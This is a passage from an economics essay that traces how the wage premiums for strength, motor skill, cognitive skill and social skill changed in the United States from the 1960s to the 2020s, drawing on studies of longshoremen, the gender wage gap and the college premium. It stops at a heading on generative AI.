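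Dockworkers' pay kept rising. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Base Wage Rates Improved by 182% Over 20 Years* (1998) found that fully registered longshoremen and clerks earned an average of $17,650 in 1977 and $82,049 in 1997. That is an increase of 80 percent after adjusting for the 159 percent rise in prices. But the basic hourly rate for unskilled work rose by only about 9 percent in real terms. Most of the rest of the gain came from longer hours, which rose from 1,509 to 2,096 a year, and from more pay at skilled, overtime and night rates. The average combines these rates, so it can't show how much of the gain came from skill.

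The number of jobs depended heavily on the port. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Longshore, Clerk, and Foreman Registration by Year* (2000) lists 14,016 registered longshoremen on the coast in 1952 and 7,599 in March 2000, a fall of 46 percent. In the San Francisco Bay Area the number dropped by 80 percent, from 5,308 to 1,056. In Los Angeles and Long Beach it grew to 4,200, more than half of the coast's total. Both areas had the same machines and the same union contract, but their job numbers diverged because the trade moved south.

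According to Air Freight News, Lincoln Fairley, the union's research director during the 1960 negotiations, later judged that longshoremen had suffered only a temporary setback and had accepted the machines partly because they made the work easier. He had helped negotiate the plan he was defending, but the pace of the decline supports his judgment for men who were already registered. Their numbers fell by an average of about 1.3 percent a year. If a working life lasts 35 to 40 years, between 2.5 and 3 percent of a workforce retires each year, so the coast's workforce as a whole could shrink that slowly without anyone being dismissed. Even the Bay Area's workforce shrank by only about 3.4 percent a year. The coal workforce shrank by more than 8 percent a year in the 1950s, far too fast for retirement to absorb.

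On the docks, much of the loss fell instead on casual workers and on young men who would once have followed their fathers into the work. They got neither the guarantee nor the retirement money, and they don't appear in counts of registered longshoremen.

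## American wages from 1960 to 2010: the measured prices of brain and brawn

Union contracts for miners and dockworkers listed the pay for each job. For other American workers, economists estimate the price of strength by combining wage surveys with government ratings of what each occupation requires. The surveys in the main studies begin in 1968. They show that jobs needing more reasoning came to pay much more, but provide little evidence that strength itself lost value after that date.

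### The price of strength was already near zero

Bacolod and Blum found no significant price for strength between 1968 and 1990, and they estimated the prices of cognitive and motor skill in the same regressions. The table gives the extra weekly pay, in 1982–84 dollars, for a job that demands one standard deviation more of one skill, with the other requirements held equal. A job one standard deviation above average demands more of that skill than about five out of six other jobs.

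| | 1968–70 | 1977–79 | 1983–88 | 1989–90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive skill | $13 | $33 | $52 | $57 |
| Motor skill | $31 | $30 | $22 | $22 |
| Strength | −$20 | −$8 | −$9 | $2 |

A draftsperson's job requires more reasoning than a carpenter's, by about one standard deviation. A difference of that size went with 5.2 percent higher pay in 1970 and 16 percent higher pay in 1990. Bacolod and Blum say the price of cognitive skill quadrupled, but their estimate for 1968–70 is so imprecise that the true price could have been zero. Measured from the early 1970s, the price rose by about 70 percent. One standard deviation more motor skill went with 8 percent higher pay in 1970 and 5 percent in 1990.

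The price of strength rose, if it changed at all. The estimate for 1968–70 is negative, with a margin of error from about −$42 to $2, and the margin for 1989–90 is from about −$10 to $14. Being strong doesn't make anyone less productive, so the negative price probably means that people in heavy jobs lacked other abilities that the ratings don't measure.

It is therefore hard to argue that the wage premium for strength collapsed in these decades, because little of it was left. It may have fallen earlier. Claudia Goldin wrote in *Understanding the Gender Gap* (1990) that pay for strength made up a large fraction of earnings in the nineteenth century, and she suggested that it still held down women's pay in manufacturing in the 1920s and 1930s. If she is right, much of the fall came between the 1930s and the 1960s, when farms, mines and warehouses were replacing muscle with engines.

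Another possibility is that the premium for strength was never large outside a few occupations. Most healthy men could do the lifting in most heavy jobs, so employers seldom had to compete for unusual strength. Even on the West Coast docks in 1950, stowing the heaviest packages paid only 5 percent extra.

Dexterity was the manual ability that clearly lost value after 1968. Machinists, toolmakers and mechanics are among the ten occupations that Bacolod and Blum rank highest for motor skill, although people often describe all factory and craft work as brawn. Counting a toolmaker's lost pay as a loss for brawn makes it seem that the price of strength collapsed, when it didn't.

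These regressions compare jobs, so they would miss a premium for strength within a job. If a strong furniture mover earned more than a weak one, both would still have the same strength rating, so the estimated price of strength would not reflect their difference in pay.

### Brain gained on brawn

Rendall followed the prices of brain and brawn over a longer period. She matched job ratings with the wages of men who worked full-time all year, and treated each wage as a payment for brain plus a payment for brawn. Her brain rating combines the general education and job training an occupation requires. Her brawn rating combines physical demands, such as lifting, climbing and stooping, with working conditions like heat, cold and noise.

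This method can't measure the absolute level of either price, so Rendall set each price's average over the whole period to 1 and tracked the difference between them. The price of brain was 0.09 below the price of brawn in 1965 and 0.27 above it in 2005, a relative rise of 0.36. The rise was 0.54 for college graduates and 0.21 for everyone else.

Rendall's result would be the same even if the price of brawn had never fallen, staying at 1 while the price of brain rose by 0.36. Bacolod and Blum's estimates fit this pattern, with pay for cognitive skill rising relative to pay for strength although pay for strength didn't fall. Rendall also found that graduates and other men earned about the same return to brawn on average, so the larger rise for graduates probably came from pay for brain.

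Her regression does not control for motor skill. Heavy jobs tend to need somewhat more of it, so part of any fall in her price of brawn could be a fall in the price of dexterity. Part could also reflect changes in pay for working conditions, for example if employers paid a smaller premium for hot and noisy workplaces as those became safer.

### Why women could gain even if strength kept its price

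Economists took up brain and brawn mainly to explain why American women's pay began to catch up with men's around 1980, just as pay among men was becoming more unequal. In 2000 Finis Welch argued that both changes could have the same cause. According to the summary of his argument in *Gender wage gap trends in Europe* (Kaya, 2023), women gain on men when brain becomes more valuable than brawn, because more of women's pay comes from brain. For the same reason, men in jobs that need a lot of brain pull ahead of other men.

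The idea is older than Welch's paper. Galor and Weil (1996), in *The Gender Gap, Fertility and Growth*, used it to explain why birth rates fall as countries grow richer. A 1993 version of their paper sets out the production function:

output = a × [αK^ρ + (1 − α)M^ρ]^(1/ρ) + b × P

In this model, men and women supply mental labor equally well, but for simplicity only men supply physical labor. More machines raise the value of mental labor, while a unit of physical labor always adds the same amount to output. Suppose a day of physical labor and a day of mental labor each earn $10. A man supplies both and makes $20, while a woman makes $10, half as much. If new machines double the pay for mental labor, he makes $30 and she makes $20, or two-thirds as much.

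The price of strength is still $10, yet the gap has narrowed by about as much as it did in the United States between 1890 and 1988, when women's full-time earnings rose from 46 to 67 percent of men's. Galor and Weil left open whether machines lower the value of physical labor at all. Their argument depends on machines replacing strength more easily than thinking, which they assumed was true "at least so far".

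In their model, women's higher relative pay then speeds up growth. Time away from work costs couples more in lost wages, so they have fewer children, and each worker in the next generation has more capital to work with. That raises the pay for mental labor again.

Rendall's model adds two choices, whether to take a paid job and whether to go to college. In its simplest version, a woman takes a job if

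(price of brain × her brain) + (price of brawn × her brawn) ≥ value of her time at home

Suppose the prices of brain and brawn both start at 1. Every man has 9 units of brawn, every woman has 4, and time at home is worth 10. Brain is spread evenly between 2 and 10 units among both men and women. All men work and earn 15 on average. Only women with at least 6 units of brain work, and they earn 12 on average, which is 80 percent of the men's average.

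If the price of brain rises to 1.25, men's average goes up to 16.5. The women who were already working now average 14, or 85 percent of men's pay. Rendall calls this the price effect. But a woman now needs only 4.8 units of brain to make a job worthwhile, so others with fewer units join the workforce and bring women's average down to 13.25, which is again 80 percent of men's pay. This supply effect can hide an improvement in what women can earn.

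The education effect works in the opposite direction. A degree adds to a woman's pay only if she takes a job, so more women go to college once they expect to work. Their average brain then rises, and the wage gap narrows faster. In Rendall's full model the supply effect holds back women's average pay at first, and the education effect becomes strong later. The gap narrows by 0.1 log points a year before 1980 and 0.5 a year afterward, compared with 0.2 and 0.8 in the actual data. (A log point is a unit of proportional change, close to 1 percent when the change is small.)

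The model reproduces 17 of the 29 log points, or 59 percent, by which the wage gap between men and women narrowed from 1960 to 2010. In a 2024 version, Rendall raised the share to three-quarters. But the model was bound to give strength a large role, because Rendall assumed no labor market discrimination and then chose the value for women's brawn that best fit the 1960 wage gap. That value was 44 percent of men's, well below the roughly 60 percent typical of strength measurements. If discrimination accounted for some of the gap in 1960, she overestimated the difference in brawn and therefore how much women gained as brawn mattered less.

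Her regression for how easily firms substitute brain for brawn also uses a steady trend to represent technology. The regression gives a very high elasticity of substitution, about 8. Other steady changes, such as the decline of unions, could have moved relative pay in the same direction, and the trend would then include their effects as well as technology's.

### How much of the gender gap skill prices explain

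Bacolod and Blum produced both the lowest and the highest estimates of how much of the narrowing in the American gender wage gap came from changing skill prices. They attributed over 80 percent of the narrowing to skill prices in their 2005 paper, but only 20 percent in the version published in 2010.

The earlier figure apparently includes much more than skill prices. In 2005 Bacolod and Blum split the narrowing of the gender wage gap into changes in workers' characteristics and changes in what the market paid for them. The gap shrank by 17.3 log points between 1969 and 1989, and they attributed 13.5 of those to changes in what the market paid. However, the characteristics included sex, so if women's pay rose relative to that of men with the same skills, for any reason, the calculation counted the rise as a change in prices.

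Only 0.2 log points of the narrowing remained unexplained, which supports this explanation. A regression that includes sex matches the average pay of men and of women almost automatically, so one would expect it to leave little unexplained. The 80 percent would include the effects of both less discrimination and the arrival of more capable women in the workforce. The published figure of 20 percent is the better estimate because it refers only to the prices of cognitive, people and motor skills. But the two versions disagree about whether people skills gained or lost value, so the results seem sensitive to how one measures skills.

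Yamaguchi (2013), in *Changes in Returns to Task-Specific Skills and Gender Wage Gap*, found a larger role for motor skill. He followed workers in a long-running household survey from 1979 to 1996. He added up the demands of every job a person had held, rather than relying on the ratings of their current job, because he assumed people learn by doing. He also allowed the same skill to earn more in a complex job than in a simple one.

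The return to motor skill fell by 68 percent and the return to cognitive skill rose by about 14 percent. Men's greater motor skill had earned them about 13 percent more pay in 1979, so the fall in its return cost them much more than it cost women. That fall accounts for 8.4 to 8.7 of the 19.1 log points by which the pay gap between men and women narrowed, or roughly 45 percent. Women's growing cognitive and general skills account for most of the rest.

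Yamaguchi deliberately left strength out of his study. He argues that computers replaced routine work that needed precise movement, while much heavy work is irregular and hard to automate. He also cites Bacolod and Blum's finding that pay for physical tasks did not decline. His study therefore explains a large part of the narrowing without any change in the price of strength.

Yamaguchi's measure of motor skill reflects access to jobs as well as ability, though, because it is based on the skills that people's past jobs required. Men held 95 percent of craft jobs in 1979, so women who had the dexterity for those jobs but couldn't get them would appear to lack it. Some of what he calls a falling return to motor skill may therefore be the loss of an advantage men had from access to well-paid trades.

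Kaya extended the comparison to six European countries, using data on men's wages from 1994 and 2008 (1995 for Austria). Her brawn rating combines strength with motor skill because the two are too closely correlated for her to estimate their prices separately. In every country, men in jobs that needed more brawn earned slightly less, after she controlled for brain, schooling and experience. This pay penalty grew by more than 30 percent in the United States and Britain. The changing prices of brain and brawn explain around 20 percent of the narrowing of the gender gap in the United States and Austria, and 7 percent in Britain.

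In Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain, the penalty for brawn shrank by between 26 and 45 percent, which pushed the gender gap wider. These countries had access to much the same machines as Britain and the United States, but Spain and Ireland were having construction booms, Italian exports were shifting toward goods made by less skilled workers, and demand for low-skill services was growing in Portugal. In Spain, more workers were also getting an education, which can lower the premium for brain. The price of brawn can evidently rise for a decade or more in a rich country if spending moves toward the sectors that use it.

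Blau and Kahn (2016), in *The Gender Wage Gap*, found that schooling and experience explained little of the American gender wage gap by 2010, while differences in occupation and industry still mattered. According to Equitable Growth's *The level and trend of the U.S. gender wage gap*, occupation and industry explained 20 percent of the gap in 1980 and 51 percent in 2010. Men still did most of the heavy work, but heavy jobs paid no premium for strength, so strength is unlikely to explain why men's occupations paid better.

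### Which women were working

A more basic objection is that women's average pay could have risen because the mix of women who worked changed. Suppose three women could earn $8, $10 and $12 an hour. If only the first two have jobs, the average working woman earns $9. If the first then quits and the third takes a job, the average rises to $11, even though each woman's potential wage is the same as before.

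Mulligan and Rubinstein (2005), in *Selection, Investment, and Women's Relative Wages Since 1975*, argue that a change in which women worked produced most of the apparent narrowing of the gender wage gap. As pay became more unequal, women who could earn a lot gave up more by staying home, and more of them took jobs. Brown University (2008), announcing the published version, said that women in powerful positions were "still being paid as their counterparts were three decades ago."

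Mulligan and Rubinstein attribute the narrowing of the wage gap between men and women to changes in which women worked and in how much they invested in their careers. They used a statistical correction that estimates how likely each woman was to work and adjusts average pay for the women who didn't. When they followed the same women from 1975 to 1993, they found little growth in average pay. Data on family background and test scores also show a shift in which women worked. In the 1970s, women without jobs came from better backgrounds than women with jobs, but by the 1980s and 1990s this had reversed.

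About half of married women with advanced degrees have worked full-time all year since at least 1970, so the mix of women working in this group had less room to change. Their pay barely gained on that of similar men. This fits the view that women's relative pay rose elsewhere because the mix of working women changed, but the brain-and-brawn theory predicts it too. Men with advanced degrees seldom earned much from strength or dexterity, so they had little to lose when pay for those skills fell relative to pay for cognitive skills.

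The narrowing pay gap among single people is harder for Mulligan and Rubinstein to explain. Married women had moved into the workforce in large numbers, but the share of single female graduates working full-time all year rose only from 67 to 69 percent between 1975 and 1995. Yet the pay gap between single women and single men narrowed from 25 to 16 log points, a larger proportional drop than among married people. Women were also marrying later, however, so the mix of single women may have changed.

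Bacolod and Blum replied that changes in women's occupations explain very little of the narrowing, so selection could matter only by bringing better workers into the same narrow occupations, and they doubted that this could have a large effect. Their reply is weak, because two women in the same occupation could easily differ in abilities that surveys don't record. They also conceded that the entry of more capable women might have caused part of the rise they found in the price of cognitive skill.

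Yamaguchi has a better answer because he knew what jobs women had held and for how long, so he could account for much of the difference between the women working in 1979 and those working in 1996. He agrees that the change in the female workforce was important, but he still finds a large effect from the falling return to motor skill. The result held when he allowed for differences between generations. However, he did not model the decision to work, so abilities that don't show up in a work history could still have affected the result.

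Rendall shows that selection and skill prices can work together. When she corrected for which women worked, the gender wage gap narrowed by only 9 log points between 1960 and 2010, instead of 29. With the same correction, her model produces a narrowing of 12. In that model, the rising price of brain changes which women work, so Mulligan and Rubinstein could be right about who was working and the theory could still hold.

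Their objection weakens the case for using the gender gap to measure the price of strength, since two-thirds of the narrowing disappears after Rendall's correction. It matters less for the prices that Rendall and Kaya estimated from men's wages alone, because women's decisions about work don't affect who is in the sample.

### Men without college degrees

Men working full-time in Yamaguchi's survey earned almost exactly the same average hourly wage in 1996 as in 1979, after inflation. He compared occupations using a larger government survey, holding the workforce's age, sex and education constant. Craft workers, machine operators and laborers all earned about 18 percent less in 1996 than in 1979. Clerical and service workers lost between 5 and 8 percent, and professionals gained 6 percent. Men held 95 percent of the craft jobs, 90 percent of the laborers' jobs and 72 percent of the operators'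 jobs.

David Autor reports in *Skills, Education, and the Rise of Earnings Inequality Among the "Other 99 Percent"* (2014) that the real earnings of full-time male workers fell between 1980 and 2012 by 11 percent for high school graduates and 22 percent for those who had not finished high school. Katz and Murphy found in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987* (1992) that the wages of young male college graduates rose by about 30 percent relative to those of less educated young men in the 1980s.

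Many men also stopped working. In 1964, 97 percent of men aged 25 to 54 with no more than a high school education had a job or were looking for one, almost the same share as among college graduates. By 2015 the share had fallen to 83 percent for the less educated men and 94 percent for graduates, according to the White House Council of Economic Advisers in *The Long-Term Decline in Prime-Age Male Labor Force Participation* (2016). If the men who left would mostly have earned low wages, the figures for those still working understate the fall in pay. This selection problem, which Mulligan and Rubinstein raised about women, could slightly distort the skill prices economists estimate from men's wages.

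The falling pay for motor skill explains only part of these losses. Yamaguchi estimates that the pay gap between male college and high school graduates widened by 23.7 log points between 1979 and 1996. The high school graduates' slight advantage in motor skill was worth about 6 percent of pay, so losing two-thirds of its value would have cost them roughly 4 log points. All changes in the pay for skills, together with changes in union pay, account for 10 to 11 log points of the widening. Most of the rest came from college graduates' faster growth in cognitive and general skills.

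Laborers are a puzzle because their work needs little motor skill, yet they lost as much as craft workers, who need the most. A fall in the price of strength could explain this, but Bacolod and Blum found no such fall through 1990. It seems more likely that something affected manual workers in general, such as weaker unions, foreign competition or displaced factory workers competing for laborers' jobs.

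Union coverage among men in Yamaguchi's survey dropped from 34 to 20 percent, and union members earned about 11 percent more than similar workers. Multiplying the 14-point drop by that premium suggests that the decline directly lowered men's average pay by only about 1.5 percent. The loss was probably larger for manual workers, who had relied on unions more than other men. Unions can also raise pay at companies that want to avoid unionization. In *Unions, Norms, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld (2011) included that effect and attributed about a third of the growth in wage inequality among men from 1973 to 2007 to the decline of unions.

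Competition from China came too late to explain the losses of the 1980s, but it hurt manufacturing workers afterward. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2013) estimated that Chinese imports caused about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. Their estimate measures jobs, so it can't be compared directly with the wage figures.

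These causes overlap. A company that faces cheap imports may automate, which reduces union membership and weakens the union's position in the next round of bargaining. Adding up separate percentages for technology, trade and unions is therefore misleading. Goldin and Katz (2012), in *Long-Run Changes in US Wage Structure*, accept that globalization, weaker labor institutions and changing norms about pay each seem to have played some part. They also point out that technology has been raising the demand for educated workers for at least a century, including decades when manual workers' wages grew quickly. New technology alone therefore does not explain why these men did so badly after 1979.

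Few men without degrees moved into jobs that relied more on brain. Rendall calculated the ratio of brain to brawn in the jobs people held, setting the 1960 average for workers without degrees to 1. Among workers without degrees, the ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.86 for women between 1960 and 2010, but only from 0.97 to 1.03 for men.

Moving to office work may not have raised a manual worker's pay. Craft workers were the third-best-paid group in 1979, while clerical and service workers were the worst paid, so a machinist who took an 18 percent cut might still have earned more than he would have in an office. Bacolod and Blum also found that, even in 1990, jobs needing more cognitive skill did not pay significantly more for people who had not finished high school.

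## Computers and the pay for cognitive skill before generative AI

Office jobs, which factory workers might have moved into after losing their own, were also changing. Long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, computers had taken over much of the arithmetic, filing and record-keeping that employers used to pay clerks to do. Yet in the United States the pay for cognitive skill rose for about two decades from the 1970s, so machines do not always lower the pay for the kind of ability they replace. The pay for cognitive skill then stopped rising or fell, and economists still disagree about why.

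### Routine and non-routine tasks

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) divided tasks by whether anyone could write down the rules for doing them. Routine tasks, such as adding up accounts or moving a windshield into place on an assembly line, are those a machine can do by following explicit instructions. A task is non-routine if people can do it but can't state the rules, because it depends on tacit knowledge gained only through practice. In 2003, driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a check were non-routine. Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, had played little part in the spread of computers by then.

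The distinction between routine and nonroutine work is separate from the one between mental and manual work. Bookkeeping is mental but mostly routine, while driving a taxi is manual but hard to reduce to rules. Nineteenth-century technology greatly increased the demand for clerks because it created more information but couldn't process it. Computers could do some of that processing themselves, because much of the work was routine.

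A production function shows how one machine can lower the pay for calculation and raise the pay for analysis:

output = (routine labor + computers)^(1 − β) × (non-routine labor)^β

Here β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on non-routine work. Routine labor and computers add together, so a unit of routine work earns only as much as the computing that could replace it costs. Cheap electricity limits the price of muscle in the same way. But routine and non-routine work multiply each other's value. For example, a lawyer who can search every past case in minutes does better research, and a manager with up-to-date sales figures makes better decisions. If β is one-half, halving the price of computing halves the pay for a unit of routine work and doubles the pay for a unit of non-routine work.

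In this model, as pay for routine work falls, workers who are nearly as good at non-routine work switch to it, while those who are much better at routine work stay and earn less.

To test the idea, Autor and colleagues combined the job ratings in the Dictionary of Occupational Titles with employment data from 1960 to 1998. They ranked jobs by how much they involved each kind of task, using percentiles of the 1960 workforce. Between 1970 and 1998, the average job moved up by 6.8 percentiles in analytical work and 11.5 in work such as managing and communicating. It moved down by 8.7 in routine cognitive work and 4.3 in routine manual work. Routine cognitive work had still been growing in the 1960s, so the timing fits the spread of computers. Industries that did more routine work in 1960 also later used more computers, although this explains only a tenth of the variation among industries.

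They estimate that changes in tasks account for 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers from 1970 to 1998. This figure is less reliable than it looks, because almost half of the effect comes from changes in the ratings of the same occupations between 1977 and 1991, and the 1991 revision updated only about a fifth of them. The rating for routine cognitive work also measures how far a job requires people to work within "set limits, tolerances, or standards", which might describe a machinist as well as a bookkeeper. The estimate concerns amounts of work, which can change without any change in pay. Evidence on pay comes from other research, including Bacolod and Blum's finding that the price of cognitive skill rose up to 1990.

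### Bookkeepers and inventory clerks

Computers changed the work of both bookkeepers and inventory clerks, but with opposite results for wages and employment. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, followed the two occupations over about four decades. The wages of accounting clerks, who include bookkeepers, rose by 39 percent while their employment fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 percent and their employment grew by 175 percent.

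They argue that automation removed different parts of the two jobs. Software took over the simpler parts of bookkeeping, and the remaining work needed more expertise, so fewer people could do it. In stockrooms, it took over the tasks that had needed the most expertise. More people could then do the job, and as MIT Sloan explains, competition from newcomers tends to push wages down. Inventory clerks were in a similar position to the shoemakers whose employers had divided a craft that took a long apprenticeship to learn into simple steps.

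If hours per worker stayed the same, employers' total spending on accounting clerks fell by only about 5 percent, because higher wages nearly made up for the lost jobs. Their spending on inventory clerks more than doubled. Computers look good for accounting clerks and bad for inventory clerks if we judge by wages alone, and the reverse if we judge by the number of jobs alone.

The 39 percent is also a rise in the occupation's average pay, not the raise a typical bookkeeper received. As with women's average pay, part of the rise could come from a change in who was working, if firms dismissed the clerks who copied figures into ledgers and kept the better-paid ones who tracked down errors. Autor and Thompson argue that automation changes how scarce the remaining expertise is, which would also raise the pay for it. Both effects are likely, and occupational averages can't separate them.

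### The college premium and the supply of graduates

The college premium is the percentage by which graduates out-earn people who finished only high school. Katz (2025) traces it from 1914 to 2023 in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*. It dipped in the 1970s, rose from 1980 to 2015 and has been flat since. In 2022, graduates earned about 87 percent more (0.626 on a logarithmic scale), according to one series reported in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026).

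Katz explains these movements as a race between technology, which raises the demand for educated workers, and schooling, which raises their supply. His model combines graduates and other workers in the same kind of production function that Rendall used for brain and brawn. It implies that

log(graduates' pay ÷ others' pay) = demand for graduates − (1/σ) × log(graduates ÷ others)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two groups. Suppose σ is 2 and new technology raises the demand term by 2 percent a year. If the number of graduates relative to other workers grows by 5 percent a year, the premium falls by half a percent a year. If that growth slows to 2 percent, the premium rises by 1 percent a year, although technology is advancing no faster than before.

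The supply of graduates grew more slowly after 1980. Americans born in 1951 had 5.9 more years of schooling at age 30 than those born in 1876, a gain of nearly 0.8 years per decade. For people born between 1951 and 1993, the gain slowed to 0.27 years per decade. Comparing the years after 1980 with 1939 to 1979, Katz attributes three-quarters of the change in the premium's growth to the slower growth in supply and a quarter to faster growth in demand. The rise in the premium after 1980 is therefore much weaker evidence of computers' effect than it first appears.

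Growth in the supply of educated workers has also lowered the pay for mental work, independently of machines. Once public high schools spread after 1910, the premiums for finishing high school and for white-collar work both fell a great deal and kept falling until about 1960. Strength could not have lost value in this way, because schools could not quickly double the number of strong people.

Katz's model works less well for recent decades. It predicts a higher premium in the 2020s than graduates earned, especially after the pandemic. Rising returns to education account for 75 percent of the growth in American wage inequality between 1980 and 2000, but only 33 percent between 2000 and 2023. INET's *Labor Day 2025 the Great Crash of the Economists* (2025), a polemic, treats 25 years of disappointing results as evidence against the whole approach. Katz thinks the model needs changes, and he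 lists remote work, AI, inflation and a tight labor market as possible reasons for the latest gap between the predicted and actual premium.

Researchers date the plateau differently. *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (2025) puts the end of rapid growth in the early 2000s, while *Recent Flattening in the Higher Education Wage Premium* reports that growth slowed progressively after the 1980s and had stopped by 2010. By either account, the plateau began well before generative AI. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *What Happened to the College Wage Premium*, the supply of graduates pushed the premium down about as much in the 1980s, when the premium was rising, as in the 2010s, so faster growth in supply does not explain the plateau. That leaves slower growth in demand, perhaps because employers became more willing to substitute other workers for graduates.

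The college premium depends on how skilled graduates are, as well as on the price of skill. Fonseca, Lalé and colleagues (2025), in *The College Premium Rollercoaster and the Rebound of Lifetime Wage Growth*, built a model in which people choose how much to study and how much to train at work. They conclude that changes in workers' efficiency drove the premium from 1940 to 2020 more than changes in relative skill prices did. Katz notes that college enrollment after 1980 grew mostly at less selective and less well-funded institutions. If the average graduate became less skilled, the premium could have leveled off while the price of skill kept rising.

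### What test scores earned

Test scores measure cognitive ability more directly than degrees do. Two large American surveys, which began in 1979 and 1997, gave young people the same military entrance test and then followed their careers. Castex and Dechter (2014) used both surveys and found that higher test scores raised wages less in the 2000s than in the 1980s.

In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, Deming (2017) made a similar comparison and added social skill. He adjusted the scores for changes in the test's format and in test-takers' ages, and compared the hourly wages of full-time workers aged 25 to 33. The table shows how much more people earned if they scored one standard deviation higher.

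| | First group (mid-1980s and 1990s) | Second group (2004–2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive skill | 20.3% | 15.1% |
| Cognitive skill, among people with equal schooling | 12.9% | 6.8% |
| Social skill | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Social skill, among people with equal schooling | 1.5% | 3.4% |

Among people with the same amount of schooling, the wage premium for cognitive skill fell by almost half. Some of the overall premium apparently came through getting a degree, and that part fell less. Cognitive skill still helped people find full-time work about as much as before.

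Kim and Kwon (2024), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes*, found that among men the return to cognitive skill fell at every level of education. This makes it unlikely that a surplus of graduates was the whole cause. But all three studies use the same two surveys, so they could share an error. Ashworth and Ransom (2019), in *Has the College Wage Premium Continued to Rise?*, compared five household surveys and found that the college premium flattened in all of them for people born from 1970 on. The premium fell for the second group, born between 1980 and 1984, only in the pair of surveys that the three studies use. If something about that group depressed the measured premium for a degree, it may also have depressed the measured return to test scores. The 2008 recession also hit these workers early in their careers.

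A drop of about a quarter, from 20 to 15 percent, is therefore probably the most that the price of cognitive skill fell for young workers. The safer conclusion is that the price stopped rising.

### Did demand for cognitive work fall after 2000?

Beaudry, Green and Sand (2016) argue in *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* that employers needed many managers, professionals and technical workers while installing computers and reorganizing around them. Once the systems were in place, employers needed fewer people to maintain them. Demand for cognitive work would therefore rise above its long-run level and then fall back, even if nothing replaced the people doing it. American investment in computers and software rose as a share of the economy until 2000, after which spending on computers fell and spending on software leveled off.

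Their employment data fit this account. The share of people aged 25 to 54 working in cognitive occupations grew quickly from 1980 to 2000 and then stalled, although the population kept getting more educated. The share of graduates aged 25 to 34 in such jobs rose by 3.3 percentage points in the 1990s and fell by 3.1 in the 2000s. Much of that swing came from one sector, which includes consulting and computer services. It employed 17 percent of young graduates in 1990, 30 percent in 2000 and about 24 percent by the end of the 2000s.

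Beaudry and colleagues argue that graduates who couldn't get professional jobs took clerical and service jobs instead, pushing less educated workers further down or out of work. If so, weaker demand for cognitive skill hurt people who had little of it. The college premium would also understate the damage, because a graduate working as a barista lowers the average pay of both graduates and the less educated workers competing for the same jobs.

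Their wage evidence is weaker. Average pay in cognitive occupations rose by 6 percent from 2000 to 2010, and by about 2 percent when they held workers' age, sex and education constant. To conclude that the price of cognitive work fell, they have to assume that workers in these jobs also became more capable in ways the survey does not record. They call this plausible and leave a fuller test to later research. They also accept that they can't rule out an unusually large boom that peaked in 2000, with a deep recession on either side.

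Deming looked at the same occupations and found that the slowdown was mostly in science, technology, engineering and math. Those jobs' share of the workforce grew by 1.33 percentage points between 1980 and 2000, then shrank by 0.12 points by 2012. The share in all other cognitive jobs, such as management, nursing, teaching and law, grew by 2.87 points after 2000, faster than in the 1990s. This is hard to reconcile with a general fall in demand for cognitive work. But Beaudry and his colleagues could still be right, because they claim that demand fell behind the supply of graduates, which was also growing.

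Over a longer period, demand for cognitive workers kept up well with the supply of graduates. *The "End of Men" and Rise of Women* (Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu, 2018) reports that the number of working-age Americans with degrees grew from 21 million in 1980 to 58 million in 2016. In each of those years, about 60 percent of graduates worked in cognitive occupations.

Skills may also lose value as a technology ages. *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* uses text data to show that new technologies need highly skilled workers at first but later become standard enough for others to use. New technologies began to appear faster in the 1970s, and the pace slowed in the 2000s. This explanation of the plateau, like that of Beaudry and his colleagues, does not require machines to have taken over analytical work.

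### Why social skill gained value

In Deming's explanation, social skill makes it easier for people to divide up work. Suppose two colleagues each need to write a report and analyze some data. One takes two hours to write and four to analyze, and the other takes four to write and two to analyze. Working alone, each needs six hours. If one writes both reports and the other does both analyses, each needs four. The swap saves time if explaining the work to each other takes each of them less than two hours, and people with good social skills explain faster. As computers take over routine tasks, the remaining work varies more, so colleagues have more to gain from swapping.

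From 1980 to 2012, jobs that needed both math and social skill grew by 7.2 percentage points as a share of American employment, and their median wages rose by about 26 percent. Jobs that needed math but little social skill shrank by 3.3 points, and their wages rose by about 6 percent. Pay and employment both grew faster in the more social jobs, which suggests that demand for sociable workers rose, since a greater supply of them would have pushed pay down.

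Cortes and colleagues point out that such jobs can grow in number without any given job coming to need more social skill, so they measured changes within occupations, using two generations of government job ratings and a collection of newspaper job advertisements. Social skill became more important in high-paid cognitive jobs than in other jobs, and the share of women tended to rise more in the occupations where its importance grew most. The pay associated with social skill rose significantly between 1980 and 2000. If women have an advantage in social skill, as the researchers assume from psychological research, this gave them another way to gain on men, unrelated to the pay for strength.

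In Deming's figures, the return to social skill rose by 1.7 percentage points, while the return to cognitive skill fell by 5.2. But he measures social skill only by how outgoing people said they were, and the two surveys asked different questions. Such a crude measure usually understates a skill's value, so the true return to social skill could be a good deal higher.

### The baseline for any effect of AI

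Any estimate of generative AI's effect on pay depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose the college premium was 60 log points in 2022 and 58 in 2026. That is 2 points below a flat path but 4 points below one that rises by half a point a year, as the premium might have before the plateau, so assuming a rise makes AI's effect look twice as large. The flat path is the better choice because the premium had stopped rising by 2015 at the latest. Using the path that Katz's model predicts would attribute to AI a gap that opened partly before generative AI arrived.

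A flat baseline is too optimistic for some groups. Bookkeeping jobs had been declining for decades before 2022, so a study that compares clerks with, say, plumbers after that year needs to subtract the earlier decline. Young workers with high test scores may also have been losing ground since the 2000s.

The wage premium for cognitive skill still had much further to fall than the premium for strength did when modern wage surveys began. In 1968, jobs that needed more strength paid no more than otherwise similar jobs. The college premium, by contrast, was higher in the decade before generative AI than a century earlier, even though far more people had degrees.

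## Generative AI and white-collar pay since 2022

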